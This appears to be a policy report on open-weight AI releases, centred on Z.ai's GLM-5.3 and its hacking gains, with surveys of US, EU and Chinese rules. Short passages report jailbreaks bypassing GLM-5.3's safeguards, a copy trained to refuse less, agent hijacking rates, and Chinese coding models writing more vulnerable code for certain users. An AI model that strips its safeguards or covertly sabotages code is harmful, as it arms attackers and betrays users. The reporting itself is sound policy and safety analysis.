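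Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2 on programming and security tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company wanted the model to get better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than intended. On Z.ai's own measurements, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

This weakens the case for filtering training data to prevent hacking. The model improved through practice, so removing documents about hacking from its original training text might not have stopped it. A developer would also struggle to remove what a model needs for hacking without making it worse at ordinary programming.

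The same jump shows the limits of testing a released model. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as a closed model from February. A month later, Z.ai demonstrated that the same base model could support a much more dangerous model. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and training environments, but a government might. OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking therefore can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

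### What Z.ai did before publishing

Z.ai planned to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards during the two-week delay, while selected security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.ai described three layers of protection: it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the third is built into the weights. The company also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with downloaded copies.

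Z.ai published the weights after 11 days. It had set an approximate date before its partners finished testing, so it probably did not expect their findings to stop the release. It had already published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while holding back the main model.

Z.ai argued that free-software developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and, Axios reports, claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. If the figures are right, the models are useful for defense, though an API could also provide most of that benefit.

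### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open-weight models are unsafe. Its report concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards".

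*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, whose tasks involve flaws in the Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April, did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks on a private Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

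In another test, the smaller Flash model combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Someone who had installed the relevant updates would presumably have been safe, but an attacker could cheaply target people who hadn't. Z.ai's delay also seems less useful because Flash's weights were available before the main model's.

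Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. This comparison matters more to people who use the two companies' services than to the decision to publish weights, because an attacker with the weights could train away even much better refusals. Anthropic made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks.

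Other measurements support Anthropic's main claim about capability. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench in July, and Z.ai later reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's 17 September assessment as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These results put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Anthropic on this kind of task, though Mythos 5 was further ahead by then.

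There were also reasons to think the alarm was exaggerated. The stronger one is that all the tests took place in isolated environments without staff defending them. A weaker one is Kimi K3's result in July, when British and American government testers found that it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. K3 is a different model, and its result is no longer very reassuring now that GLM-5.3 has completed full attacks.

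OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the other side. He wants more American open models, and Nvidia sells the chips to run them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

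### Which result should stop a release?

The reasoning behind gpt-oss suggests that a developer should withhold a model's weights if the most dangerous version someone could make from them could give serious help with severe harm, and much more help than any open-weight model already available. If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding another achieves less. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because small increases in risk can add up over several releases.

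GLM-5.3 comes close to failing on both counts in cybersecurity. It matched a model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release, and by Z.ai's own figures it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. The case for stopping its release still isn't conclusive, since defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws. A similar result in biology would be a much stronger reason to withhold the weights, because defences there take years to build.

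The threshold also needs a safety margin, because a worst-case test measures what one team achieved with the methods available at the time, and people will have better methods in a year. A developer has to allow for those improvements before publishing the weights.

### Who should run the test?

The developer is best equipped to run a worst-case test because it has the weights, the training software and people who know the model. But it also has the strongest reason to find the result acceptable. A competitor has the opposite incentive, so findings from either need checking.

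Government institutes have a less direct stake in sales, though they have national interests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, so outside testing before release is possible. They would need the weights or the developer's help with retraining to run a full worst-case test, because through an ordinary API they could test only the model as shipped.

The timing of an assessment matters as much as its independence. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after Z.ai published the weights, and Anthropic's report appeared 35 days after. Both could warn defenders but came too late to affect the decision to release. Z.ai could have asked outside testers to finish before the release, and published their findings with its reasons for going ahead.

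### What delay and staged access achieve

A short delay gives defenders little time to fix flaws. If companies fixed 20% of the remaining flaws in their software each month, as in the earlier invented example, they would fix about 8% in 11 days and almost half in three months. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured already gives them far more time than Z.ai's delay added.

Staged access does more than delay alone because defenders can use the new model to find flaws in the meantime. Anthropic says partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had roughly four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws companies repaired, and small organisations that were not partners had to wait for others to send them updates.

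Even a delay of months would help little in biology. If filtering or removable modules work on large models, a developer would do better to publish a version without the dangerous biological knowledge.

Publishing a retired closed model, such as the original GPT-4, would probably add little risk once open-weight models had overtaken it, but it would also do little for defenders. The developer should still run a worst-case test first, because an old model that is behind overall may be ahead in one dangerous subject. Further training can also add a great deal to a model that people thought they understood, as happened with GLM-5.2.

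## What have governments decided about open weights?

The United States has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, but so far has limited only some government use of them. The European Union excuses developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model is especially powerful. China encourages its developers to publish their models. None of the three has broadly stopped companies from publishing capable models, and none can recall the copies people already have.

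### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. President Biden had ordered the study the previous October. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA considered how much risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence about capable open-weight models and to be ready to act if the risks grew.

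In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan, released in July, called for more open-source and open-weight models despite concerns that Beijing could benefit, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). The plan let developers decide whether to publish their weights. It also asked the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and political bias.

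When NTIA reported, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Two years later, it was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American officials who wanted businesses to use open models now had to decide whether to encourage the use of Chinese ones too.

### The July 2026 debate over a ban

US officials had discussed ways to limit Chinese models since 2025, and K3's release revived the idea. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays a report by Axios, describes several options. The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to its Entity List of companies with restricted access to American technology. The National Security Agency could warn businesses about security risks. An executive order could require American hosts to guarantee that a Chinese model is secure and accept liability if it isn't. The Commerce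 Department had also circulated draft rules in summer 2025, but officials who feared overregulation got them dropped.

Z.ai's case casts doubt on the article's suggestion that American companies would probably need a licence to use a listed developer's technology. The developer has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face, an American company, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The list mainly controls what Americans supply to a company, so it does little to stop them downloading a file that the company gives away.

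Senior officials considered going further by banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers, and also considered sanctions, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, the administration set these measures aside and turned to making American models more competitive. The July open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others was part of the companies' campaign against the measures.

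The same report says that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. However, OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Both accounts could be true if the companies wanted measures narrower than a ban, such as penalties for distillation. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

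Officials can also discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball, who predicted that the government would create just enough regulatory risk to deter heavily regulated businesses. He warned that if it also scared off the big cloud companies, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

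By November the administration was considering something similar. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times, described a plan to make companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb, which it would cover, said it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers.

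On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration had a "clear and long-standing policy" of strong support for open weights (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). There is less evidence of practical support. In August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

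### Open weights and the White House tests

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review before release. On 4 August the White House told American developers that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the White House may never publish the programme's terms.

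Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says the programme also excludes American open-weight models and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had made such a jump, though a voluntary American programme would have given Z.ai little reason to delay the model's release.

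The exemption concerns who has to submit a model before release, and the government still tests some open-weight models. CAISI had already tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and it assessed GLM-5.3 in September. The exemption is roughly the opposite of what the risks suggest, because a closed developer can still add safeguards after a bad result, while an open-weight developer can't add them to downloaded copies.

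### Bills before Congress

The bill most directly about open weights is H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans introduced on 27 August 2026. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but the full committee, the House and the Senate would all still have to vote on it. Headlines such as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) made the subcommittee vote sound like a bigger step than it was. The online bill tracker PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee (*H.R. 10152 (119th)*). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

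*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by his office, explains that the bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what stops people using American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with American ones. The bill would not ban any model. The comparisons could be useful, but the department would not be a neutral judge because it would also have orders to promote American open models.

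Other bills would regulate powerful models whether or not their weights are public. The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, one of its two authors, Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so her version may matter more than the original.

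The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers could not shut down an open-weight model running on a customer's servers, although a host could shut one down on its own. The revenue test probably excludes most open-weight models.

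A draft Senate bill reported in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would be useful for open weights only before they are published.

### What the European Union's AI Act requires

The AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It treats some open models more leniently, but the exemption is narrower than people often assume.

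| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for following EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
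| Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The Act does not require the full training data, so a model can qualify without being open source in the strict sense.

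Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it allows only research, restricts large users or requires a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because big resellers need Moonshot's permission. GLM-5.3-Flash's MIT licence should qualify.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. With the rule of six operations per weight for every token, the calculation is simple:

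training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B comes out just under it, at 7.8 × 10^24. Kimi K3 is far larger than either but uses only about 50 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion training tokens. An efficient model could therefore be much more capable than Llama and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities or its number of users, so it could still cover such a model if it acted in time.

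In the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that models with systemic risk lose the exemption because publishing a model, though it tells people more about it, doesn't alone make it safe enough to excuse the developer from the other duties. They also noted that complying may be harder after an open release. For this reason, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the model is finished.

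The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

It is still unclear how the Commission will use these powers against a developer of open weights. It can order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would depend on every user deleting their copy. Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model do not take on its developer's duties, because under the guidelines this generally happens only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

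### China's support for open models

The Chinese government supports open models as part of its industrial policy. In an August 2025 plan, the State Council promised to help open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open projects. The eight agencies' manufacturing package of January 2026 continued this policy.

State media also present openness as something that sets China apart. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accuses the Evans bill of double standards because it would promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The editorial cites figures from Vercel, an American service that routes requests to different models, where open-weight models handled 54% of tokens on 25 August. The figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers on one service, but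 not how long Beijing will support open release.

China's binding rules mostly concern services. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on political content, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chat services, and training a model to satisfy the censors can affect the weights they publish. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as American models did, even when it tested downloaded copies in English, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

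Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by 11 days, which shows that a Chinese developer can see a reason to wait but isn't evidence that the government limits releases. Xiaomi and Z.ai both published powerful models during the year, so any official concern about misuse has not ended the general policy of support.

### Limits on use in government and infrastructure

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work. They also recommended removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that an order from the Department of Homeland Security already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies. The recommendations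 would extend such limits to other Chinese developers.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, gives some of the evidence for these limits. CrowdStrike, a security company, found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. In June 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the US government.

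This would worry any agency that lets a model write its software. But the flaws could be an accidental result of training on political content, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Some of its other evidence is out of date. It cites CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's 2025 models were 12 times more likely to be hijacked than American ones. In CAISI's 2026 tests, however, publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

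Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, criticises the House report for being vague about the specific risks. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks they might miss problems in any AI system. He also says that DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees investigated, treats everything its models produce as untrusted. This precaution would also protect a company from an American model's mistakes.

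Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a closed model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban that covered Chinese models only under their original names would not apply to Anysphere's model. Extending the ban to every model built on a Chinese one would require companies to disclose what they built on. According to the Manhattan Institute, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were also built on Chinese models, so the broader ban could remove some of the American competition the lawmakers want.

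### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. To get more American open-weight models, the Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

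The argument for a schedule is that American companies publish weights irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next release. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and old enough not to threaten the companies' business. The institute thinks such models exist but admits the range is narrow.

Claude Opus 4.6 might be a candidate for open release. In November 2026 it was nine months old and still 16 points ahead of Kimi K3 on Arena. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, about as capable at hacking, so publishing Opus 4.6 might add little hacking risk. Its ability to help with biology would need separate testing, including on copies trained not to refuse. Anthropic would also lose some revenue from the model, and rivals could distill a downloaded copy without opening an account.

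The trade binds only laboratories that want the protection, so those that value cooperation less than keeping their older models closed can decline. Congress would also have to define "capable", or a laboratory could meet its schedule with small models that few people wanted. Uren agrees with the broader aim of building better American alternatives, as does Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Such alternatives could reduce reliance on Chinese models without restricting what anyone may download.

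### What a law can reach after publication

The main measures differ most in whom they bind.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on weights already copied or published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models in the EU | Can fine them or order withdrawal, but can't retrieve copies |
| Mandatory tests before release | Developers the law can reach | None on existing copies; stops foreign releases only if other countries also require tests |
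| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators of costly systems with high revenue | Could stop a large hosted service, but not private copies |
| Limits on government and infrastructure use | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | Stops these users from running the models, wherever they came from |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | US companies | May discourage use |
| Antitrust protection for open releases | Laboratories that claim it | None, but gives users an alternative |

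Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests could prevent an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it could not by itself stop Moonshot from publishing one in China. The US government could order Hugging Face to remove the files, but Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, and one person with an external disk could copy K3 and post it elsewhere. The EU already requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, including open-weight ones, but they can do the evaluations themselves and don't have to wait for approval.

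Export controls have the same limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they are published. Chips are one such chokepoint. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting restricted chips abroad does not affect existing copies of Kimi K3, but it could delay K4.

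Governments could also regulate the companies that host models. K3 needs about 16 expensive chips, so most American companies that use it will rent access, and a rule for cloud providers would affect them. Such a rule would do much less to stop an attacker, who could rent servers in another country for a few hours or use a smaller model at home.
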